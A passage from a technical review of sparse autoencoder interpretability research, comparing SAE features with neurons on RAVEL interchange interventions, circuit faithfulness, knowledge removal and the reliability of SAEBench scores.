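| 524k | 61.4 (22) | 68.0 (46) | 69.6 (65) | 72.5 (115) | 75.6 (227) |
| 1M | 59.1 (19) | – | 69.3 (73) | 72.0 (107) | 74.2 (207) |

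At every width, the score rises by 10 to 15 points from the lowest L0 to the highest. Width matters far less. At an L0 near 70, scores differ by only 1.5 points across widths, although the largest dictionary is 64 times as wide as the smallest. Wide dictionaries have an advantage at high L0, where the 524k dictionary scores slightly higher with 227 active features than the 16k dictionary does with 445.

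Each entry comes from a single dictionary, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. Google also trained the wider dictionaries on more text, with 4 billion tokens at 16k, 8 billion from 32k to 524k, and 16 billion at 1M.

As L0 rises from 22 to 445, the 16k dictionary's cause score rises from 51 to 72 and its isolation score from 69 to 78. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs must pack several concepts into each active feature, which makes the concepts harder to separate. But a sparser dictionary also reconstructs worse, and with the error left out it loses more of the model's knowledge about the city. Either explanation predicts that both scores would rise. Repeating the sweep with the error restored would help to tell them apart, because the hidden vector would then keep the knowledge that the features miss. If losing that knowledge lowers isolation, the isolation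 score should drop much less at low L0.

The dictionaries with the best scores are not very sparse. Vafaii and colleagues got their best BatchTopK results with target L0 values of 400 to 800, while Gemma 2 2B's hidden vector has 2,304 dimensions. At 800, a typical token has more than a third as many active features as the vector has dimensions. Earlier work found features easiest to interpret at an L0 of 20 to 200, so the SAEs that most cleanly change the country the model associates with a city are not the ones with the most interpretable features.

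### Is the effect of width larger than seed noise?

Two SAEs with identical settings but different random seeds learn different dictionaries and get different scores. Vafaii and colleagues measured this variation by training BatchTopK SAEs, and a hierarchical variant called Matryoshka BatchTopK, with five seeds at each of four widths. They used 50 million tokens and whitened the hidden vectors, meaning that they rescaled them to vary equally in every direction. The table gives the mean disentangle score and the standard deviation across seeds, with the target L0 in brackets:

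| Width | BatchTopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 72.9 ± 0.5 (400) | 73.1 ± 0.3 (400) |
| 65k | 74.5 ± 0.5 (800) | 73.7 ± 0.4 (400) |
| 131k | 75.1 ± 0.3 (600) | 73.9 ± 0.2 (400) |
| 524k | 74.8 ± 0.4 (800) | 74.3 ± 0.3 (400) |

The standard error of the difference between two five-seed means is about 0.2 to 0.3 points, so BatchTopK's gain of roughly 2 points from 16k to the larger widths is not seed noise. Some of the gain comes from sparsity, though, because the best L0 was chosen separately for each width. With L0 fixed at 400, BatchTopK rises from 72.9 at 16k to 74.0 at 65k. With L0 fixed at 800, it rises from 74.5 at 65k to 74.8 at 524k, which is within the noise. The Matryoshka SAEs all have the same target L0 and gain 1.2 points over a 32-fold increase in width.

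Width therefore has a real but small effect, and for BatchTopK most of it occurs below 65k. These runs all use one layer of one model, so the variation across seeds does not measure how much the scores would change at another depth. Depth mattered a great deal in the earlier studies.

### Splitting and absorption

Other SAEBench metrics get worse as dictionaries grow, although wider dictionaries reconstruct better and their individual features are easier for a language model to describe. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) shows the improvement in reconstruction at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With L0 between 36 and 38, one version of the paper's SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.62 at a width of 4,096, 2.28 at 16,384 and 2.12 at 65,536, but the share of features that were ever active fell from 97 to 53 to 28 percent. The widest dictionary had 16 times as many features as the narrowest but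 only about 4.6 times as many active ones.

Karvonen and colleagues found that, for most kinds of SAE, wider dictionaries were worse at isolating concepts. One of their tests, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. The test removes a small set of gender features, usually 20, and measures how well the classifier then identifies professions. For a fixed number of removed features, the score fell as dictionaries grew.

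Feature splitting is one possible reason wider dictionaries did worse. A narrow dictionary may have one feature for Asian cities, while a wide one has separate features for East Asia, South Asia and so on. Removing a fixed number of features from the wide dictionary then removes less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by removing between 5 and 500 features, and for most non-hierarchical SAEs the wider dictionaries still did worse.

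Absorption is harder to work around. Suppose a city in India has the hidden vector $a + i$, where $a$ and $i$ are orthogonal unit vectors for Asia and India. With one feature for each direction, two features are active and their activations sum to 2. If the India feature instead has the decoder direction $(a+i)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reproduce the vector alone, with an activation of about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, L0 falls from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty is smaller. Training therefore favours an India feature that includes Asia, and an Asia feature that is active on every Asian city except the Indian ones.

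Suppose the goal is to change only the continent, with Paris as the base city and Mumbai as the source. In the first dictionary, moving the Asia feature is enough. In the second, the Asia feature is inactive on Mumbai, and moving the India feature would change the country as well as the continent, so no choice of features can change one without the other.

By this reasoning, absorption should lower the RAVEL score, but splitting should do little harm because the mask can select as many of the pieces as it needs. Splitting could still matter if some pieces are rarely active in the mask's training data. RAVEL scores do not fall steadily with width, so either absorption is uncommon for these attributes or better reconstruction makes up for it. The general finding that wide dictionaries isolate concepts worse comes mainly from tests that remove features, and it does not carry over directly to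 interchange interventions.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, discourage absorption through their training loss. The loss adds up several reconstruction errors, each computed with only the first $m$ features of the dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

In the runs by Vafaii and colleagues, $M$ contains 4,096, 16,384 and the full width. The first 4,096 features have to reconstruct the hidden vector as well as they can on their own. If this group includes the Asia feature but not the India feature, the Asia feature has to be active on Mumbai, because nothing else in the group can represent the continent. The later features can add detail. General concepts tend to end up in the early features and specific ones in the later features, which is why researchers call this design hierarchical.

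Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were the only kind that improved at isolating concepts as dictionary size increased. They also had the best RAVEL scores at a width of 65k and an L0 between 40 and 200, but above an L0 of 200 they were often no better than the others. The five-seed results are similar. At the high L0 values that suit RAVEL, Matryoshka SAEs tie with BatchTopK SAEs at a width of 16k and score 0.5 to 1.2 points lower at larger widths. In Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on spurious correlation removal disappeared, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representation of the tested concepts.

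Rankings of this kind can also depend on training details. In the first release of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption, but after the team improved its training procedure, ReLU SAEs had the most. The team believes absorption was low in the first set because many features were dead, meaning they were never active.

### Changing how the SAE infers and learns

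A standard encoder computes each feature's activation from one weighted sum of the hidden vector, regardless of which other features are active, so it cannot fully correct for interference between overlapping directions. BeFOND, Vafaii and colleagues' method, replaces the encoder with a guess about which features are present, which it refines over several steps. During these steps, features that already account for part of the hidden vector suppress others that point in similar directions. Statisticians call this "explaining away". For example, if rain accounts for the wet grass, there is less reason to think the sprinkler was on.

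In ordinary gradient descent, a dictionary feature that is active on one token in a million gets few updates. BeFOND also uses the Fisher information matrix to rescale updates by how often each feature is active, so that under idealised assumptions rare and common features learn equally fast.

BeFOND scored 78.6 on RAVEL at a width of 16k, 81.4 at 65k, 81.6 at 131k and 82.7 at 524k, with standard deviations of at most 0.2 across three seeds. At the largest width, it scored 7.9 points higher than BatchTopK, with higher scores for both cause (80.0 against 71.9) and isolation (85.4 against 77.6). That gap is several times larger than any improvement BatchTopK gets from increasing width. BeFOND's score at the largest width is about 4 points below the supervised reference of 87, if the two papers' test settings are close enough to compare.

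BeFOND's results call for caution because the results table lists the number of inference steps but not L0, which strongly affects the RAVEL score. Training settings also differed between widths, so some of the gain from 16k to 524k may not come from width. Inferring features in steps is not enough by itself, since a comparison method that does this but learns its dictionary with a standard optimiser scored below BatchTopK at every width. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

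Vafaii and colleagues emphasise that 50 million training tokens were enough to beat Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on 8 billion, a ratio of 160. But they computed the whitening statistics from 500 million tokens, and counting those would reduce the ratio to 16. More training text may also matter little for this score, since their BatchTopK SAEs, also trained on 50 million tokens, scored 74.8 at a width of 524k, less than a point below the best Gemma Scope dictionary of that width.

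Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of SAE on activations from three models, using 5, 25, 50 or 500 million tokens and keeping the other settings fixed. RAVEL scores did not rise consistently with more text, but the features learned depended heavily on the amount. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the 500-million-token dictionary, compared with 29 percent of those learned from 50 million. Two dictionaries can therefore do about equally well on functional tests and still consist mostly of different features. A set of features that changes the country attribute in one dictionary may have no counterpart in the other, so a good RAVEL score is weak evidence that those particular features are the model's own units.

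### Grouping features into subspaces

All of these SAEs give each feature a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this assumption itself causes splitting, because some of a model's features have more than one dimension. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the hidden vectors for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order, and an ordinary SAE for that layer had 77 features that responded to month names.

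Their first argument counts directions. Suppose a feature occupies $d$ dimensions, its vectors have length $t$, and the SAE may use at most $k$ directions at once, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To reproduce every vector with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the SAE needs at least

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a feature that fills a plane ($d = 2$), with one active direction at a time, the exponent is 1. Halving the permitted error then doubles the lower bound on the number of directions. If the SAE may use two directions at once, two are enough to reproduce the whole plane exactly.

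Even then, an L1 penalty favours extra directions. For the vector (3, 3) and the loss $\tfrac12\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert f \rVert_1$, with one feature along each axis, the best activations are 2 and 2. The loss is then 5, with 1 from reconstruction error and 4 from the penalty. Adding a third feature along the diagonal reduces the loss to 3.74, because one activation of 3.24 replaces the other two. The third feature adds no new information, since the first two already span the plane.

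Their alternative, SASA, gives each unit a small subspace instead of one direction. On GPT-2 small, they used 4,096 groups of six directions and kept the 20 groups with the strongest response on each token. Within an active group, all six numbers can vary without a sparsity penalty, so the group can represent a whole ring. A separate penalty shrinks dimensions that the group does not need.

They measured absorption on ten families of concepts, including months, countries and colours. SASA's average absorption was 23.9 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for Matryoshka SAEs, the best of the ordinary kinds. They also trained a classifier to predict which member of a family a token named, using either one SASA group or up to six SAE features. It was right 86.2 percent of the time with SASA and 68.9 percent with the best ordinary SAE. But SASA reconstructed activations slightly less accurately,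 and its groups were harder to describe in words.

To test for causal effects, Dalili and Mahdavi chose one group for months and one for weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They either removed the part of the hidden vector that lay in the group's subspace or added a steering vector from the group. Then they measured the total probability that the model gave to month or weekday names as the next word:

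| Intervention | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace | 86.1% → 40.9% | 90.0% → 45.2% |
| Add the vector, strength 1 | 5.6% → 34.6% | 5.0% → 52.0% |
| Add the vector, strength 2 | 5.6% → 78.7% | 5.0% → 80.1% |

Control vectors had much smaller effects. Removing them left the probability at 84.7 percent or more for both families, and adding them raised it to at most 12.0 percent. So the chosen groups influence whether the model names a month or a weekday, although much of the probability remained after those groups were removed.

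The score adds up the probabilities of all twelve month names, so an intervention that always produced "January" could do very well. The score therefore does not test whether a group carries the variable "which month". An interchange intervention would test this by taking a prompt such as "Two months after March is", giving the group the values it has for June, and checking whether the answer changes from May to August. The group is a plausible place to look because its activations for the months form a complete ring, but this evidence comes from activations alone.

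### The missing neuron baseline

None of these studies compares SAE features with neurons on interchange interventions. SAEBench has neuron baselines for other purposes, and finds that a classifier reading one SAE feature detects concepts much better than one reading one residual-stream dimension, and that a language model finds SAE features easier to describe than MLP neurons. For RAVEL, the SAEBench paper describes only a principal component analysis baseline and the supervised reference that includes DAS. Vafaii and colleagues compare SAEs only with other SAEs, and Dalili and Mahdavi compare their interventions only with control vectors.

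Ranking SAEs against each other therefore doesn't show whether any of them beats neurons. Neurons might do well on the RAVEL score, because masked neurons have no reconstruction error and the score rises as dictionaries become denser and reconstruct better. In MIB, neurons led SAE features by 1 to 4 points on city attributes, averaged over layers. Extra width alone would probably not close the larger gaps, but a less sparse dictionary might. BeFOND's lead over BatchTopK is larger than any of these gaps, though MIB and SAEBench use different swaps and scores, so the comparison is rough. Running the SAEBench mask over the 2,304 raw dimensions at layer 12 would test directly whether SAEs beat neurons.

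Google DeepMind has since released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the collection of dictionaries that MIB used, but a limited search found no RAVEL scores for it.

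## Circuits and feature removal

Interchange interventions test which units carry a chosen variable, such as a city's country. Other experiments start from a behaviour, such as choosing the right form of a verb. Researchers look for the units that the behaviour depends on, keep only those units or remove them, and measure how the model's answers change. These experiments can show how few units a behaviour needs. But because researchers don't have to say in advance what any unit represents, the experiments don't directly show whether any of those units isolates a variable.

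### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a part of a network that accounts for the network's behaviour on a task. Its nodes can be attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or SAE features, and some methods also select edges, the connections between nodes. To test a circuit, researchers ablate every node outside it, usually by fixing each one at its average activation over the task's prompts. This removes information that differs between the prompts, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and keeps what they share.

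They then compare this reduced model with the intact one. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong answer, averaged over prompts. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the value when only the circuit works normally, $m(M)$ is the value for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with every node ablated. Suppose the full model favours the right verb by 4 points, the fully ablated model by 0.5 and the circuit by 3.3. The faithfulness is then 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. Its ideal value is 0, because a circuit that contains everything relevant leaves nothing behind.

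A type of unit is sparse for a task if small circuits of those units come close to both ideals. A unit that mixes the subject's number with unrelated information counts as one node, just like a unit that carries only the number, so the variables in a small circuit may not be cleanly separated.

### Subject-verb agreement with SAE features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made the main early case that SAE features form smaller circuits than neurons do. They studied how Pythia-70M, a very small research model, handles subject-verb agreement. Each example pairs two sentence openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, so "The teacher" should continue with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". Some openings put a misleading noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or a whole clause, as in "The athlete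 that the managers like".

They trained SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, each with 64 times as many features as its input has dimensions. They also treated the reconstruction error at each location as a separate node. The features and the error add up to the original vector, so inserting the SAEs doesn't change what the network computes.

To find the important nodes, one could swap each node's activation for its value on the paired sentence and record how $m$ changes. This change is the node's indirect effect, but measuring it requires a separate run of the model for every node. Marks and colleagues estimated it from gradients instead:

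$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = (a' - a)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\Big|_{a_i}$$

Here $a$ is the node's activation on the original sentence, $a'$ is its activation on the paired one, and the $a_i$ are $N = 10$ evenly spaced points between them. This method, integrated gradients, handles curved relationships better than a single gradient. For example, if $m$ is the square of the activation, raising the activation from 0 to 2 raises $m$ by 4. The gradient at 0 is 0, so an estimate from that point alone would be 0, while averaging the gradient over the ten points gives an estimate of 4.4.

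Fewer than 100 nodes of the feature circuits explained most of the model's performance on held-out sentences, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

However, the feature circuits could include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector counted as a single node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they repeated it without the error nodes. Leaving out the MLP and attention SAE errors did limited damage, but leaving out the residual-stream SAE errors severely disrupted the model. Some of the small circuits' performance therefore came from information that the SAEs had failed to capture as features.

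"Sparse Feature Circuits" examines one circuit in detail, for sentences with a clause between subject and verb. Some of the circuit's features respond to the number of the subject and promote matching verb forms. Others respond to the start of the clause and help carry the number to its end. Together, these features look much like a variable for the number of the subject. But the paper used a high threshold to keep the circuit readable, and the remaining 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

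They also used feature removal to repair a classifier that relied on gender to tell professors from nurses, because the two matched perfectly in its training data. SAEBench's test of spurious correlations poses the same kind of problem. A person looked through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent for profession and fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, close to chance, for gender. The paper's upper reference for neurons reached 75.5 percent for profession and 73.2 percent for gender, so the features separated these two concepts better than neurons did, at least in this small model.

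### The same task with MLP neurons

In the agreement experiment, Marks and colleagues used "neuron" to mean any dimension of a vector the network passes along, including the outputs of the MLP and attention blocks. These differ from MLP neurons, which are inside the MLP block and outnumber the dimensions of the hidden vector. A matrix converts the MLP neurons' activations into the block's output.

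The number of nodes in a circuit can depend greatly on whether the nodes are MLP neurons or MLP output dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, each active MLP neuron adds a multiple of a fixed 4,096-entry vector to the MLP output, and typically few of those entries are zero. A circuit of neurons needs one node to keep this contribution, while a circuit of output dimensions may need thousands.

Arora and colleagues tested this by adapting the code that Marks and colleagues released. They used the same four kinds of sentence, with 300 training pairs and 40 held-out pairs for each, but switched to Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope SAEs. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output dimensions, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

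Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they scored the nodes. Their method, RelP, computes gradients through a simplified copy of the model, which replaces each non-linear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the prompt being studied. Llama's MLP blocks, for example, use the function $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant. At $x = -1$ the function outputs −0.27. Its true slope there is 0.07, so multiplying the slope by the input gives −0.07, about a quarter of the output. With $\sigma(x)$ held constant, the slope is 0.27 and the product is −0.27, equal to the output. RelP also holds attention weights constant, and it needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. RelP uses the simplified copy only to choose the nodes, and the faithfulness tests run on the original model.

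With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and residual-stream SAEs not at all. Arora and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. They also got small neuron circuits when they scored nodes from single sentences instead of sentence pairs.

The 1,500 neurons in Pythia and the 200 in Llama are not directly comparable, because the two studies used different models, dictionaries, kinds of neuron and scoring methods. The comparisons within Arora and colleagues' study are more informative. They indicate that much of the earlier advantage of SAE features came from comparing them with an unfavourable kind of neuron, and that some of the rest came from the scoring method. MLP neurons also have no reconstruction error, so their circuits need no equivalent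 of SAE error nodes.

Neurons can be sparse without carrying variables, so Arora and colleagues also examined a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model might first find Texas and then Austin. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, their method found 257 neurons with high scores on this question. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state, and the changes fit each group's supposed role. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, produced capitals of other states.

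One neuron at layer 23, which responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of them. However, the researchers chose the 23 neurons because they looked meaningful, and picked a suitable multiplier for each group. A stricter test would give the Texas group the activations it has in a question about a Californian city and check whether the answer becomes Sacramento. The researchers also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

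### Units in MIB's circuit track

Mueller and colleagues included SAE features only in MIB's track on causal variables, so its circuit track does not compare SAE features with MLP neurons. The circuit track covers submodules such as attention heads and MLP blocks, the edges between them, and neurons, defined as single dimensions of a hidden vector.

To compare circuits made of different units, Mueller and colleagues express size as a share of the network's edges. Keeping one dimension of a submodule's output counts as keeping that fraction of each of its outgoing edges. They compute faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes and approximate two integrals over the share $k$ of edges kept:

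$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

A circuit that omits components that work against the right answer can perform better than the full model, with a faithfulness of, say, 1.2. This improves its circuit performance ratio, which measures how well the circuit performs, but worsens its circuit-model distance, which measures how far its behaviour departs from the full model's in either direction.

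The choice of unit matters a lot even without SAEs. On indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, the best edge-level methods had a distance of 0.03 to 0.04, the best node-level method had 0.26, and random circuits had 0.69. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor node-level scores to the fact that including a node also includes all its outgoing edges. Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on this benchmark, but this result is about scoring and does not compare SAE features with MLP neurons either.

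### Editing names in a known circuit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested SAE features in a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped. GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Its attention heads for this task use three attributes of the prompt, namely the name of the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues built supervised features for these attributes. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. To change Mary to another name, they subtract Mary's feature and add the other name's.

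They ran three tests on the supervised features and on SAEs. The first checked whether the model could still do the task when reconstructions replaced the real activations, and how badly it did when only the reconstruction error was left. The second tested whether they could control the model's output by removing one SAE feature and adding one from a prompt with the desired name. An edit succeeded if the model's next word was the same as after inserting the real activation from that prompt. Because a dictionary with one feature for every combination of attributes could pass by overwriting the whole activation, they also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. The third checked whether features were active on recognisable sets of prompts, such as those with a particular name, and whether edits with such features still worked.

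Standard SAEs trained on prompts from the task reconstructed the activations well but gave much worse control than the supervised features. Top-k SAEs and gated SAEs (which separate whether a feature is active from how strongly) came close to the supervised features, especially when the edits could use any feature regardless of its interpretation. But these SAEs were also trained on the task's prompts, and the top-k SAE had three active features to match the three attributes. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did poorly on reconstruction and even worse on control. The results are encouraging for SAEs trained on the right data, but they are weaker evidence about released dictionaries such as Gemma Scope, which were trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues did not test neurons as an alternative.

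### Removing factual knowledge

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, came down clearly on the side of SAE features. They argue that these are better units than MLP neurons for studying factual knowledge. Their prompts ask for facts such as the official language of a republic or the owner of a product, and their models are Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs. For each fact, they set the chosen features or neurons to zero and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer:

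$$\Delta\mathrm{Prob} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

They also computed an interpretability score of the kind that Cunningham and colleagues used.

| Units | ΔProb, 2B | ΔProb, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features, residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| SAE features, MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
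| SAE features, residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| MLP neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Removing a single feature from the residual stream after the MLP lowered the probability by about 60 percent, roughly three times the effect of removing a single neuron.

Chen and colleagues remove neurons by setting their activations to zero and leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. To remove features, they encode the activation, set the chosen features to zero, decode, and insert the result without adding back the reconstruction error. The measured drop therefore combines the effect of removing the features with the damage from imperfect reconstruction. For example, if the right answer starts with a probability of 0.50, reconstruction alone lowers it to 0.30, and removing the features lowers it to 0.10, the reported relative drop is 0.80. Measured from the reconstruction,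 the drop is only 0.67, and reconstruction with no features removed would already give a reported drop of 0.40.

Chen and colleagues do not report the drop from reconstruction alone, so we cannot correct their figures for it. The reconstruction formula in their appendix uses the transposed encoder in place of the decoder, although these SAEs have separate decoder matrices. If the code does the same, the damage from reconstruction could be large.

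This helps explain why their conclusion differs from those of the swap-based benchmarks. A bad reconstruction raises the score in a removal test that counts only lost probability, but lowers it in an interchange intervention, where the model must still give a particular answer. Destroying an answer is also easier than changing it correctly. For example, removing a feature that carries everything about Paris would erase the information about which country it is in, but the feature would fail an isolation test because it also carries Paris's other attributes.

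The two studies also compared features with different kinds of neurons. MIB found that SAE features did no better than dimensions of the residual stream, whereas Chen and colleagues removed MLP neurons. An MLP neuron contributes at only one layer, while a residual-stream feature can draw on everything the earlier layers have added, so removing one neuron and removing one feature do not remove comparable amounts of information. The fairest comparison in the table is between MLP neurons and features of the MLP activations. That gap is smaller but still large, at 0.45 against 0.73 in the 2B model.

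The way the units were selected probably does not explain the gap. The neurons were chosen by integrated gradients, which estimate each neuron's effect on the right answer, and the features by how active they were. Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that this difference should have favoured the neurons, although the numbers of units removed could also differ. Arora and colleagues scored MLP neurons and SAE features in the same way, allowed error nodes, and found no such advantage for features, but they used a grammatical task and a different model.

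One experiment by Chen and colleagues checks for side effects. They finetuned the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as phone numbers and addresses, and then erased these facts by setting weights in the MLP layers to zero. When they used features to choose the weights, the models failed on about 70 percent of reworded questions about the private facts and still answered about 70 percent of unrelated questions. When they used neurons, the models failed on only about 25 percent of the reworded questions and answered about 20 percent of the unrelated ones. This is better evidence for features than the drop in probability, because removing too much lowers the score on unrelated questions. But the neuron method deletes a whole column of weights for each neuron, while the feature method deletes selected entries, so the finer editing may explain part of the advantage.

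### The effect of one feature across contexts

Comparing two reconstructions avoids the problem of reconstruction damage. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran the model once on the full reconstruction and once on the reconstruction with a single feature removed. The difference between the two outputs is due to that feature alone. They repeated this on up to 64 prompts per feature to test whether removing a feature always changes the output in the same way.

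The change to the hidden vector always points in the same direction, because removing a feature subtracts a multiple of its decoder direction. Its effect on the output can still vary, since later layers process the change together with the rest of the prompt. To measure the variation, Hoang and colleagues record the change in the scores of all possible next tokens for each prompt and scale it to length 1, which gives a vector $v_i$. They then average the similarity of these vectors over all pairs of the $n$ prompts:

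$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i^\top v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if removal always has the same effect apart from its size, and near 0 if the effects are unrelated. Further tests check for weaker patterns, such as effects that all lie in a space of a few dimensions.

They applied this to three SAEs from SAEBench at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. For facts about cities, they used the features that a learned binary mask had selected for changing the country. The table leaves out a few features with rarer patterns.

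| SAE | Selected by the mask | Enough prompts to analyse | No clear pattern | A few dimensions | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 | 6,620 | 1,078 | 5 |
| Top-k | 2,828 | 1,167 | 718 | 424 | 14 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 3,654 | 1,750 | 1,211 | 530 | 6 |

Almost none of the selected features has one consistent effect on the output. This limits their use for steering, which usually adds a fixed direction to get a predictable result. It is weaker evidence against the idea that features carry causal variables, because a good variable can have different effects in different prompts. For example, removing a feature for "country: France" should lower the score of "France" when the prompt asks for the country but do nothing when it asks for the continent. However, features that carry only fragments of a variable, or several variables at once, would also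 have inconsistent effects, and this test cannot distinguish these cases.

The sizes of the selected sets may matter more for whether a few features carry a variable. The mask selected about a fifth of the ReLU dictionary to change one attribute. The number needed is probably much smaller, because many of these features are rarely active and whether the mask selects an inactive feature is nearly arbitrary. Even so, 1,167 of the features selected from the top-k SAE had a measurable effect on at least eight prompts. A large set is partly to be expected, because changing any country to any other may require different features for different countries.

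Hoang and colleagues also studied features that may support an operation instead of storing a fact. They used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase or translating a word after a few examples. For each task, they selected features that were active on at least 90 percent of the prompts. Removing these features, this time with the reconstruction error added back, hurt the model far more than removing similar random sets. On a task that assigns arbitrary labels to words, removing nine top-k features cut accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing random sets left it at 94 percent. However, only three of the 239 features selected across all tasks and SAEs had one consistent effect on the output.

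This is reasonable for a feature that helps the model copy, because the output it supports changes with the word to be copied. It also means that an interchange intervention could easily miss such a feature, because the intervention transfers only the difference between a feature's activations on the two prompts. If the feature is about equally active on both, the intervention transfers almost nothing, however much the model depends on the feature.

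## Can the tests be trusted?

Many of the score gaps between SAE features and neurons, and between one dictionary and another, are only a few points. Such a gap is evidence only if repeating the test barely changes the score and better dictionaries score higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (David Chanin, May 2026) examines whether six of the tests in SAEBench meet both conditions.

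Sparse probing measures how well a classifier detects a concept from a few SAE features, and a newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Autointerp measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the test with the biased profession classifier. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks whether classifiers for other professions degrade less. The sixth test is RAVEL.

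### Repeating a test on the same dictionary

Chanin ran each test five times on one dictionary, the 65k Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and changed only the random seed. Any variation is then noise in the test. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two dictionaries with one run each must differ by more than

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\, s \approx 3.93\, s$$

before the gap is significant at the 5 percent level. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 allows for estimating $s$ from only five runs. On a scale from 0 to 100, some of the results were:

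| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 76.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 72.2 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Autointerp | 83.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 17.4 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 9.4 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 70.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| RAVEL cause | 67.6 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| RAVEL isolation | 73.6 | 1.8 | 7.1 |

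(The last gap follows from the formula. The audit's own table of gaps leaves isolation out.)

The disentangle score is the average of the cause and isolation scores, but it varies far less than either. If the two varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 instead of 0.1, so they must move in opposite directions. Presumably the mask selects more features in some reruns than in others, which raises the cause score by about as much as it lowers the isolation score. Two dictionaries can therefore differ by 5 points on cause alone without any real difference between them. On the 16k Gemma Scope dictionary, the disentangle score had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the smallest reliable gap is about 1.2 points.

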